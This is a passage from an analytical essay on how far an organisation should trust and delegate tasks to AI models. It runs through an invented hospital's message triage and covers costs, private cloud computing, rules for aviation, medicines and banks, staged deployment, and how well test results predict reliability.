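The rival view also gains support if the same performance becomes cheaper. Suppose a later small model matched today's cloud model, catching 97 urgent messages with 297 false alarms, at $0.001 a message. A new cloud model that caught 99, with as many false alarms and at the old price of $0.05 a message, would then cost an extra $490 a week and avoid two misses. The extra spending would break even if each avoided miss were worth $245.

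An organisation that always takes the strongest model may not see its costs fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of running frontier models meanwhile rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. If the hospital's cloud price tripled and the new model caught no more urgent messages than the old one, the break-even would rise from $19 to about $219.

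The hospital would also have to keep measuring as new models come out. *Same Context, Different Agents* used GPT-6 Astra at October prices, and by 17 November 2026 Epoch AI had published a test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Six weeks of the hospital's inbox contain about 600 urgent messages, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 97% to within about 1.5 percentage points, but only if nurses read all 60,000 messages to find them.

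## The view that the model must run where the data may stay

Zellinger and Thomson treat privacy as one more cost to weigh against errors. People who put location first think the privacy of some data shouldn't be weighed this way, so they compare accuracy only among models that can run where the data may stay.

The argument is strongest where a disclosure would be permanent and would hurt somebody who had no say in it. If a patient's messages leak, nobody can make them secret again, and the patient suffers the harm even though the hospital gets most of the benefit from a cheaper or more accurate model.

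Suppose the invented hospital isn't allowed to send its messages out. It then can't use the cloud model, despite that model's 97 catches, and has to choose between its small model, a better model on its own machines, and nurses who read everything. If a miss costs $1,000, the small model costs $9,000 a week and the cloud model $4,094, so the rule costs the hospital $4,906 a week, or about 49 cents a message. A larger on-premises model that made no more errors than the cloud model would save $5,396 a week in misses and nurses' time compared with the small one, so the hospital could spend up to that much more each week on running it.

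### How firm the limit is

The limit may come from a law, a contract, a duty of professional secrecy or the organisation's own policy. Laws often allow organisations to send data out under certain conditions. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, generally lets a hospital use an outside company to process patient records if the company signs a contract to protect them. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, also requires a contract with any company that processes personal data on another's behalf. It sets extra conditions for health data and restricts transfers to countries outside the European Economic Area.

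A contract with a research partner can be stricter than either law, but the parties can renegotiate it. The organisation can change its own policy whenever it likes. The belief that the data can't leave may therefore rest on outdated legal advice, and the hospital should check with its lawyers before it accepts five extra misses a week.

### Four places to run a model

| Where the model runs | Who could read the data | What the organisation has to trust | What size of model fits |
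|---|---|---|---|
| On-device | The user, and anyone who breaks into the device | The makers of the device, its software and the app | A few billion active parameters on a phone |
| On-premises | The organisation's administrators, and intruders in its network | Its own staff and security, and its software suppliers | Any model it can obtain and afford hardware for |
| Private cloud that outsiders can check | By design, only the user | The chip makers, the published software and the people who inspect it | The large models that the provider offers there |
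| Ordinary cloud service | Provider staff with enough access, and anyone who steals their credentials | The provider's promises and its contract | The largest models |

Memory is the main limit on which models a device can run. A model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 1.5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, and one with 70 billion takes up 35. Larger models are also slower. *BaseRT* (2026), which presents software for running models on Apple's chips, reports 126 tokens a second from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a basic M3 chip and 45 from a 3-billion-parameter one.

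Apple can fit a larger model, with 20 billion parameters, on some of its devices by keeping the parameters in flash storage and loading only 1 to 4 billion of them into working memory at a time. Other models of this type select which parameters to use for every token, but flash storage is too slow for that. Apple's model selects them once for each prompt and then reselects from time to time as it generates text.

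An on-premises server can hold a much bigger model, but usually not one of the strongest, because their developers rarely hand over copies. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, points out that running models locally shifts the cost to hardware, memory, energy and management, and that Intel has a commercial reason for promoting the idea.

Customers of an ordinary cloud service mostly have to take the provider's word for how it handles their data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's alternative, points out that outsiders generally can't verify a provider's promise not to record certain data, and that a software update could start recording it by accident. Administrators fixing an outage can often reach almost everything on a server, and so can a criminal who steals their passwords. These weaknesses are real, though Apple is promoting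 its own system by describing them.

The first two options in the table keep the data on machines the user or organisation controls, but that doesn't always make a leak less likely. Apple argues that data on users' devices is safer partly because it is scattered, so an attacker has no single place to break into. An on-premises server lacks this advantage because all 10,000 of the hospital's weekly messages pass through it. If it is poorly maintained, it could well be easier to break into than a large provider's cloud.

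### How a private cloud can be checked

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for its devices. In the original design, a request goes through these steps:

1. The phone prepares the request, along with some routing information that doesn't identify the user. A single-use credential proves that the request is valid.
2. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
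3. Apple's load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, offers the phone a small group of servers that are likely to be free. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer one person's requests to a server that an attacker controls.
4. Each server supplies cryptographic proof of the software it is running, which is called attestation. The phone compares this with a public log, whose entries Apple can't remove without detection. It encrypts the request so that only servers running listed software can read it.
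5. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Administrators have no way to log in remotely, and only measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave the server.
6. Outside researchers can download the software and check that it matches the log.

The server still has to read the message in unencrypted form. *PCC* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls the design "exceptional" but explains that Apple needs this access because methods of computing on encrypted data don't yet scale to large language models. A flaw in the software or chips could therefore expose a message while the server is processing it.

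Phones may also send data to software that outsiders haven't yet had a chance to inspect, because Apple promises only to publish each version within 90 days of entering it in the log. To encourage inspection, Apple has released some of the source code and rewards people who report serious flaws, as its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains.

In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, so users there also rely on hardware from Google, Intel and NVIDIA. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software on any component that could leak user data if tampered with. Apple also said that the protections would be phased in over a summer preview period, so the earliest users did not have all of them.

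Google's version, Private AI Compute, also uses outside relays, anonymous credentials and attestation. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) reports that an external auditor reviewed the first release. Google published digests of the server programs, which are short fingerprints that change whenever a program changes. Outsiders can use a digest to detect that Google has altered a program, but not to learn what the program does. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. At launch, users therefore had to trust Google and its auditor more than Apple's users had to trust Apple.

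Neither system settles the legal question. Attestation proves which software handled a message, but a law or contract may depend on which country the server is in and who has signed which agreements. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked whether apps with regulated users could keep their data in a particular region. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple and Google had not disclosed which of Google's cloud regions were involved. A hospital that must keep its data in the country would need that information even if the encryption were strong.

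The hospital may prefer to rent similar equipment for a model of its own. InfoQ reports that Google has begun previewing cloud machines with NVIDIA chips that shield data during processing, and that the security company DigiCert provides independent attestation.

### How Apple and Google divide the work

Apple released Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, on 14 September 2026. It uses five models that Apple developed with Google, two of which run on devices and three on servers.

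The smaller on-device model has 3 billion parameters. The larger one has 20 billion and provides more expressive voices and more accurate dictation, but only on newer hardware such as the iPhone 17 Pro. The index that Siri uses to search a person's messages, emails and photos also works entirely on the device, according to Apple (2026). The servers run a general model, an image model and a stronger model for complex reasoning and for agents that use tools. Only the stronger model runs in Google's data centres.

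In the examples in Apple's privacy notice, a model on the phone prioritizes notifications, while a request to generate an image goes to the servers. The notice explains this split by how much computing power a task needs and doesn't mention how sensitive the data is. A complicated question about a medical letter could therefore go to a server even though the letter is sensitive.

This is awkward for an organisation whose first concern is where its data is processed, because the phone's software determines where each request runs. Users can export a report of the requests sent to Private Cloud Compute, as SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data* explains, but by then the data has already left the phone. A hospital that lets its staff use the assistant for work has in effect accepted both locations. Availability also varies by country. Apple said in June that Siri AI would not initially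 be available on iPhones in the European Union, or at all in China.

Google divides the work on its Pixel phones in much the same way. SiliconANGLE's *Google details cloud-based Private AI Compute system for securing Pixel data* (2025) reports that some models behind the Pixel 10's features were too large for the phone, so Google ran them in its cloud. TechInformed lists the first uses as more timely suggestions from the Magic Cue assistant and summaries of voice recordings in more languages.

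Apple's announcement makes it hard to tell how much accuracy a user loses when a request stays on the phone. It compares the new models with their predecessors, and the two server models for text with each other, but it doesn't compare the phone's models with the server models.

### Reasons to run a model locally that have nothing to do with privacy

A local model keeps working when the network fails. *Local AI vs. Cloud AI for Enterprise Workloads* (Noles, 2026) recommends local models for offline work and for tasks that need a quick response, such as transcribing speech as somebody talks. Response times are also easier to predict, because requests don't cross the internet or wait behind other customers' requests. A server that many colleagues share can still slow down at busy times, but the organisation can see why and buy another server.

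Cloud services can also have quotas. Sims reports in *Apple iOS 27 brings long-awaited Siri AI overhaul* that some cloud-dependent features in Apple's 2026 software have daily limits unless the user pays for a subscription.

For a task that needs verified reliability, the best of these reasons may be that the organisation controls which version of the model it runs. If the hospital measures its small model's sensitivity at 92%, the model it tested stays the same until the hospital replaces it, although the messages may change. A cloud provider can retire a model or alter the software around it, and the hospital would then have to test again. This advantage is clearest on-premises, because on a phone the manufacturer usually decides when to update a built-in model.

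### What local models make harder

A version that never changes also keeps its faults. A cloud provider can correct a model for all its customers at once, and Google says it often updates its private cloud to deal with security and reliability problems. Each copy of an on-device model stays faulty until its user installs the update, and some users never will. If the model runs on-premises, the hospital's staff have to learn of the fault, test the new version and install it.

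Filtering also tends to be weaker when a model runs on the user's own device. A provider that hosts a model can run others to screen requests and answers, and can add a filter as soon as it learns of a new kind of misuse or dangerous advice. A phone has little memory to spare for a second model, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can usually switch the filters off.

The loss of a central record matters most for monitoring tasks. When Private Cloud Compute handles a request, Apple may record its approximate size, the features involved and how long it took, but not what the user asked or what the model answered. Apple therefore can't check past answers for mistakes. *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) reports a new setting for people willing to share data to improve Apple's models, but those who opt in may not be typical. Both companies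 can also collect anonymous statistics from many users, but these won't include a count of wrong answers unless something has already recognised them as wrong.

Suppose the hospital's messages went to 200 clinicians, each with the small model on their own phone and no shared record. Each would receive about 50 messages a week, with one urgent message every two weeks. The model would still miss eight urgent messages a week across the group, but each clinician would have a miss only about once every 25 weeks. Even a clinician who discovered all of their own misses would probably attribute them to bad luck. If most of the misses across the group involved the same kind of emergency, nobody would see enough of them to notice the pattern.

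The hospital can avoid this by running the model on its own server. The messages then stay in the building, and the hospital can store each one with the model's decision and have auditors count the errors in a sample. But the hospital must also protect this additional store of patient data and decide who may read it and how long to keep it.

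## The view that consequences and checkability set the limit

People who reason from consequences start with the task, before they compare models or machines. They ask how bad the worst plausible error would be, and whether anyone would notice it in time to put it right. Auditors can find a patient's missed message in the stored record, for example, but by then the patient has already waited. A model has to pass a test to be eligible for the task, but the answers to these questions decide how much the organisation delegates.

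If an organisation knew every term in the cost rule, this view would add little, because the rule already counts how bad an error is and whether somebody catches it. The case for separate limits is that the estimated error rate, *p*, may be wrong without anyone finding out. Suppose the hospital measures the small model's sensitivity at 92%, then takes on a clinic whose patients write differently, and its true sensitivity falls to 60%. Misses rise from 8 a week to 40, and the nurses see nothing unusual. If the same model were drafting replies for a nurse to edit before sending, and the drafts got worse by as much, the nurse would probably notice within a morning, and the hospital would lose some of her time. An organisation can therefore protect itself against a bad estimate of *p* by delegating drafting much more freely than flagging.

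Someone still has to decide which errors are plausible. Almost any task could conceivably lead to a death, so a rule based on the worst imaginable error would forbid almost every task.

### The root in safety engineering

Aircraft engineers deal with this by listing the ways a system could fail and tracing what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. They assign each failure to a severity class, and the class determines how rarely it may happen. European guidance for large aeroplanes, known as AMC 25.1309, has four classes of failure that affect safety:

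| Severity | Typical effect | Highest tolerated probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

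The tolerated rate falls 100-fold at each step. The top class also requires a second barrier, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

Nobody could confirm a rate of one failure per billion flight hours by testing alone, because that would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers reach that rate by combining components. If two independent components each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

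That reasoning doesn't carry over well to software, because a faulty line of code fails whenever the same conditions recur rather than wearing out at random. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, therefore uses the severity class to determine how rigorously developers must specify, review and test a program, and doesn't assign the program a failure rate. Language models have a similar problem. A model that misses one slang phrase for chest pain will probably miss it again, and a second model trained on similar text may miss it too, so the hospital can't multiply the two models' error rates as if the errors were independent.

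A strict tolerance also makes the choice of model less important than the check on the messages it doesn't flag. Suppose the hospital will accept at most one urgent message in 1,000 going unnoticed, or one every ten weeks. The small model misses 80 in 1,000 and the cloud model 30, so neither is close to meeting that limit alone. A check would have to catch 98.75% of the small model's misses or 96.7% of the cloud model's. Even if nurses recognise every urgent message they read, they would have to read about 9,300 unflagged messages a week with either model.

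### Which properties of a task matter

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on delegation, including its complexity, duration and cost. Four of them do most of the work here:

- Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences of failure would be.
- Verifiability is how difficult and costly it is to validate the outcome. Where validation is hard, as in open-ended research, the delegator needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight.
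- Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. Tomašev and colleagues contrast sending an email with drafting one, and would put tighter limits on authority and liability around irreversible actions.
- Contextuality is how much outside information the task requires and how sensitive that information is. A task that needs a lot of context exposes more private data, while an organisation can more safely give a context-free task to an agent it trusts less.

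The last of these makes the location of the data one consideration among several, where the previous view would settle it first.

They give flagging a database entry as an example of a reversible action. In a monitoring task, a nurse can remove a flag that the model should not have raised, but if the model misses a patient who needs attention, the resulting delay becomes irreversible as the patient gets worse.

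The same small model could therefore have quite different permissions within one inbox:

| Task | Worst plausible error | Who would notice in time | How much to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply for a nurse to edit | Wrong advice in the draft | The nurse, before sending it | Drafting, but not sending |
| Route messages that a nurse has found non-urgent to a department | A day's delay | Staff in the wrong department | All of it, after a trial |
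| Flag urgent messages | A patient with an emergency waits for days | Often nobody | The order of reading, but not the decision to leave a message unread |
| Close messages without a reply | A patient with an emergency never hears back | Often nobody | Nothing |

Tomašev and colleagues also argue that oversight should change with conditions. Fixed checkpoints can work in a stable setting, but uncertain work needs people who can step in when something unexpected happens. They point out that for high-consequence tasks, rigorous monitoring may cost enough to make an AI agent more expensive than a person.

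### Rules for medicines and banks

Regulators have begun to write similar reasoning into guidance. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company following it defines the question and the model's exact role in answering it, assesses the risk, plans how to establish that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The risk depends on both how much the model's output counts beside other evidence (model influence) and how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be (decision consequence).

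The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants and send them home. The model alone would decide, and a participant it misjudged could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the risk is high. Drug B comes in vials, and a model checks images of every vial for the wrong fill volume. The consequence of an error is high too, but staff also measure the volume in a sample from each batch. This lowers the model's influence, so the overall risk is medium.

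Under the FDA's approach, companies have to judge how severe the consequences of a wrong decision would be without regard to how they use the model. An extra check can therefore reduce the model's influence on the decision, but not the severity of the consequences. The FDA expects stricter performance criteria for high-risk models, though it gives no figures. It mentions only in a footnote that some risk methods also consider how easily someone could detect the harm.

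Sampling would protect patients less well at the hospital than in the vial example. A filling fault is likely to affect many vials in a batch, so a sample can reveal it before the batch leaves the factory. Nurses who read a sample of unflagged messages can estimate how many urgent ones the model misses, but they help only the patients whose messages are in the sample.

The FDA's guidance was not binding when it appeared in January 2025. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, still calls it a draft on its page *FDA AI Credibility Framework*, updated on 18 October 2026.

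European regulators proposed a firmer limit for medicine manufacturing. Their draft Annex 22 covers critical uses of AI, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It permits only models whose parameters stay fixed in use and which always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications" (GMP is good manufacturing practice). An expert in the process must set the acceptance criteria before testing, and the model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. The company must therefore measure how well its people do the job now, which many companies may never have done.

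The draft also lets a company test a model less if a human operator makes the final decision, as the consultant Sachin Bhandari explains in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The company must then monitor the operator's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual worker. Depending on how critical the use is, it may also have to review every output.

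Bhandari gives an example of what such a review can miss. A client used a tool to classify production problems by risk, and the client's quality team approved each classification. A later review of several months' results showed that one packaging site had never received a "high" rating. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it rated problems low or medium when it didn't find familiar words such as "sterile". Some of those problems should have been rated high, but each classification had looked reasonable to the person who approved it.

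A limit based on the type of model is easy to enforce but doesn't track risk very closely. Under an equivalent rule, the hospital couldn't use either of its language models to flag urgent messages, but it could use a crude statistical classifier. The drafters may still drop the exclusion. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) says its 2025 consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI, and it held a workshop on the question in June and July 2026. The exclusion was still in the draft on 4 November 2026, when Bhandari's article appeared.

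In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replacing 2011 guidance for American banks. Under the new guidance, how closely a bank should examine a model depends on the model's purpose and on how much business relies on its output. A bank generally validates a model before first use, but if an urgent need prevents that, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies also warn that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misuses it, which is close to the central claim of this view.

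The April guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative AI and agents on the grounds that they are changing too fast. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that covers both. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by the potential consequences, the authority a bank delegates and the degree of human oversight, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), reversibility also matters, and the framework's four illustrative risk tiers range from tools under full human control to partly or fully autonomous ones with a high impact on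 consumers or finances.

The OCC assigns no fixed controls to those tiers. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026; the title uses the US government's new term for AI) describes the wording as largely permissive, with much of it about what a bank "may" or "could" do. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, also have risk tiers for their examiners. In both sectors, regulators have adopted severity classes without the numbers that make the aviation classes so demanding.

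### Granting a task in stages

An organisation that is unsure how far to trust a model can extend its permission gradually. The British government has accepted recommendations for staged authorisation of AI in health care, with closer monitoring after release, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). In the hospital, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the nurses read | Evidence needed to move on | What would send the model back |
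|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Everything, without seeing the model's flags | The model meets the marks set in advance, overall and for each common kind of emergency | Failing a mark |
| Every output checked | Flagged messages first, then all the others the same day | The marks still hold in daily use, and an unread miss would do little harm or come to light in time | A new pattern of misses, or signs that nurses are skimming |
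| Samples checked | Flagged messages and a random sample of the others | Many months without a serious miss or a rise in the miss rate | One grave miss, or more misses in the sample than agreed |
| Unattended | Flagged messages only | | A serious complaint, a failed audit or a change to the model |

A six-week shadow run would measure the small model's sensitivity fairly well, but showing that a model meets a strict tolerance takes far more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses no more than one urgent message in 1,000, the hospital would need to see it catch about 3,000 urgent messages without a miss. That would take 30 weeks, and nurses would have to read all 300,000 messages that arrived in that time. The cloud model misses one urgent message in 33 on average, so it would almost certainly fail in the first week or two.

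When staff check every output, the model saves them no reading, but urgent messages reach a nurse sooner, and staff learn how the model behaves while a mistake still does little harm. But people may check less carefully once the model is usually right.

Moving from checking everything to checking samples is the risky step in a monitoring task. If the nurses read 1,000 of the small model's roughly 9,400 unflagged messages each week, they would find on average fewer than one of its eight misses. If misses then doubled, a rule strict enough to avoid most false alarms would have only about a 70% chance of detecting the change within ten weeks, and by then the model would have missed about 80 more urgent messages than expected. On this view, the flagging task should stay at the stage where nurses read everything, even if the model does well in its trial. Routing messages to departments could progress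 to unattended use, because the receiving staff would notice most mistakes.

The hospital should write down the marks and the triggers before the shadow run, so that the results can't influence them. Staff who are counting on the savings shouldn't be the only judges of whether the model has passed. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies recommend review by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made.

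A model should also lose its approval for a task when it changes. According to Scilife, a software vendor, draft Annex 22 allows a manufacturer to introduce a retrained model only as a controlled change, after assessing the impact and repeating any necessary tests. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a supplier's update or a new prompt changes a system's behaviour after the bank has validated it. If the hospital uses the cloud model, it would need either a contract requiring the provider to announce updates or a regular test that would reveal them.

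Withdrawal works only if something can take the model's place. If the hospital has cut its nursing hours because the model sorts the inbox, it can't go back at short notice to having staff read 10,000 messages a week, and managers will be tempted to explain away a bad result. American regulators have started asking banks how they would shut down autonomous systems, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* recommends procedures for suspending a system and for reversing harmful actions it has already taken, but a hospital that suspends its model can't reverse a week's delay.

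### How Apple withdrew its news summaries

Apple's withdrawal of its phones' summaries of news app notifications is a public example. In December 2024 the BBC complained that a summary shown under its name falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. In early January, before Luke Littler had played the final of the world darts championship, another summary reported that he had won the title.

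Apple at first promised an update that would make it clearer when a notification was a summary. On 16 January 2025, it switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3. The public version followed on 27 January, about six weeks after the BBC's complaint. Summaries for other apps continued, now in italics. Apple brought news summaries back in September 2025 with iOS 26. Users could now choose whether to have them, and Apple warned that a summary might change the meaning of a headline.

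Apple stopped using the model for one kind of task but kept using it for others. The summaries of private messages presumably contained mistakes too, but someone who gets a garbled summary usually opens the message and sees what the sender wrote. Someone who glances at a false headline under a trusted broadcaster's name may never open the article, and the headline also harms the publisher and the person named.

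The case is less encouraging as an example of error detection. The phones produced the summaries themselves, so Apple probably had no central record of them to audit, and it learned of the errors from publishers' complaints. Apple doesn't appear to have published an error rate when it suspended the feature or when it restored it, so outsiders can't tell whether the summaries became more accurate or Apple mainly shifted the checking to its users.

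### When the human alternative is worse

Limits of this kind can do harm if the people who would otherwise do the task are worse at it. Suppose nurses who read all 10,000 messages get tired and miss 5 of the 100 urgent ones, while the cloud model misses 3. A hospital that forbids the model because its misses are silent accepts two extra misses a week, even though the nurses' misses are silent too. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes a similar argument about banks. It says the 2011 guidance dealt with the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance also recognises the risk of not using models.

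A defender of limits can reply that the hospital can use both the model and the nurses. If the model decides the reading order and the nurses still read everything, an urgent message goes unnoticed only when both miss it. If their errors were independent, that would happen about once in seven weeks. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, because a vaguely worded message is hard for anyone, but even if the nurses overlooked all three of the model's misses, the total would be no higher than with the model alone. With a limit on leaving messages unread, the hospital therefore gives up the savings but doesn't make patients less safe.

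The reply also works when no nurse reads the messages. If nobody checks the inbox overnight, the hospital could let the model wake an on-call nurse whenever it flags a message. If the model missed an urgent message, that message would wait until morning, as it did before. Patients would be no worse off unless they or the staff had come to rely on the model. The model should be compared with what would happen without it, so a limit that assumes a careful human reader doesn't protect patients when no one is reading the messages.

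But savings can also matter for safety. The hospital might prevent more harm by spending most of the $19,800 a week on another emergency doctor instead of reading non-urgent messages. Someone who sets limits by consequence can't dismiss this possibility, and can only question how well the hospital knows the numbers behind it. The least certain number is often the nurses' own miss rate, because a hospital that has always relied on people may never have counted what they overlook. An organisation has much better grounds for removing a human check when researchers have compared both arrangements on the same kind of cases, as they have in trials of cancer screening.

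## Whether test results predict reliability in use

A trial of that kind measures error rates on the cases in the trial, but the organisation needs to know the rates on later cases. The two can differ by chance, and a larger trial reduces that risk. They can also differ because the later cases are of another kind or because the model has changed, and a larger trial doesn't help with either.

### How many clean trials are enough

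Suppose a model gets every test case right. Its true error rate may still be well above zero, because a model that fails once in 200 cases has a 61% chance of getting through 100 of them without a mistake. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

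If a model makes no mistakes in 300 trials, the results support a claim that its error rate is under 1%. A claim of under 0.1% requires 3,000 trials without a mistake. A single mistake in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, so a model that fails once needs roughly 475 trials to support a claim of under 1%.

A monitoring task has two error rates, which are estimated from very different numbers of cases. One week of the hospital's inbox contains 9,900 non-urgent messages, enough to measure the small model's false-alarm rate of 5% to within half a percentage point. The same week contains only 100 urgent messages, so the interval for the model's sensitivity is much wider.

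The bound assumes that the organisation drew its test cases independently and at random from the messages the model will face. Suppose somebody made 300 test messages by rewording 30 originals ten times each. If the model either handles every wording of an original or fails on all of them, the test effectively contains 30 cases, and a result with no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is under 10%.

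Errors in the field cluster too. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) analysed 479 occasions when self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads. Waymo's rate of these events per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent, and once they allowed for that, the fall was no longer distinguishable from no change.

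Choosing the model with the best test result also weakens the bound. If an organisation tries 20 models on the same 300 cases, and each has a true error rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one makes no mistakes. Rewriting a prompt and rerunning the test until the model makes no mistakes has the same effect. In both situations, the organisation needs a final test on cases it did not use to choose the model or prompt.

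The bound is also much looser for any one kind of case. If 8% of urgent messages describe the same unusual emergency, a test with no failures on 300 urgent messages supports only the claim that the failure rate for that emergency is under 12%.

### Average success and consistency

Two models can have the same error rate but fail in different ways. Suppose model A always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has an independent 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Over five attempts at each task, A succeeds every time on 80% of tasks, but B is expected to do so on only about 33%, because 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

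It isn't obvious which model is better. An organisation can learn which tasks A fails and give them to someone else. B's failures are unpredictable, but running B several times and taking the majority answer reduces them. If five runs were independent, their majority answer would be right 94% of the time. This doesn't help with A, because it fails the same tasks every time.

The small model reads each of the hospital's messages once, so the average determines how many urgent ones it misses. Consistency determines whether a second reading would help. If the eight weekly misses fell at random, running the model twice and flagging a message whenever either run flagged it would cut them to fewer than one a week. It could also add as many as about 470 false alarms. If the model always misses the same messages, a second run would catch none of them, and patients who write in a certain way would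 be at risk every time they wrote. The hospital can find out which is the case by rerunning the model on a week's 100 urgent messages, which costs ten cents each time.

Real systems seem to mix the two patterns. METR is a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

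### The Princeton study of agent reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to measure reliability separately from average success. They divide it into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all. The main formulas are:

| Dimension | What it measures | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
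| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of one task end the same way | The average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | How well accuracy survives rewording, tool faults and changes of format | Accuracy under the change ÷ accuracy without it, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is its confidence (0 to 1) and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
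| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of a violation) |

Model A scores 1 and model B scores 0.36 on the consistency formula. The full consistency score also reflects whether the agent takes similar steps each time and uses similar amounts of time and money. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

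The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two collections of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In addition, they changed data formats and made some tool calls fail.

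Over about 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools, though some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. This matters for any scheme that uses confidence to decide when to hand a case on.

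Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a large model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more between runs. But the formula scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success, so a high score alone does not justify choosing the smallest model that passes. In the tracker, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while another succeeds on 50.3% and scores 0.55. An organisation should therefore look at a small model's consistency on tasks it can usually do.

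Five runs also overstate an erratic model's consistency, because some of its results agree by luck. Model B would score about 0.49 on average over five runs, compared with 0.36 over very many. However, the consistency figures in the study's earlier preprint are too low, because the original formula wrongly gave zero to every task with a mixed result, even four successes out of five.

### How far the study can be trusted

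Rabanser and colleagues point out that their two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of real work, and that they used only one agent program with each. They used GPT-4o to judge safety violations, and its judgements may be unreliable. They also switched off the deliberate randomness in the output of models that allow it, so ordinary use may be less consistent than their results. With 26 airline tasks, even a perfect score would show only that an agent fails on fewer than about 11% of such tasks. Running each task five times doesn't change that, because repeated runs add no new tasks.

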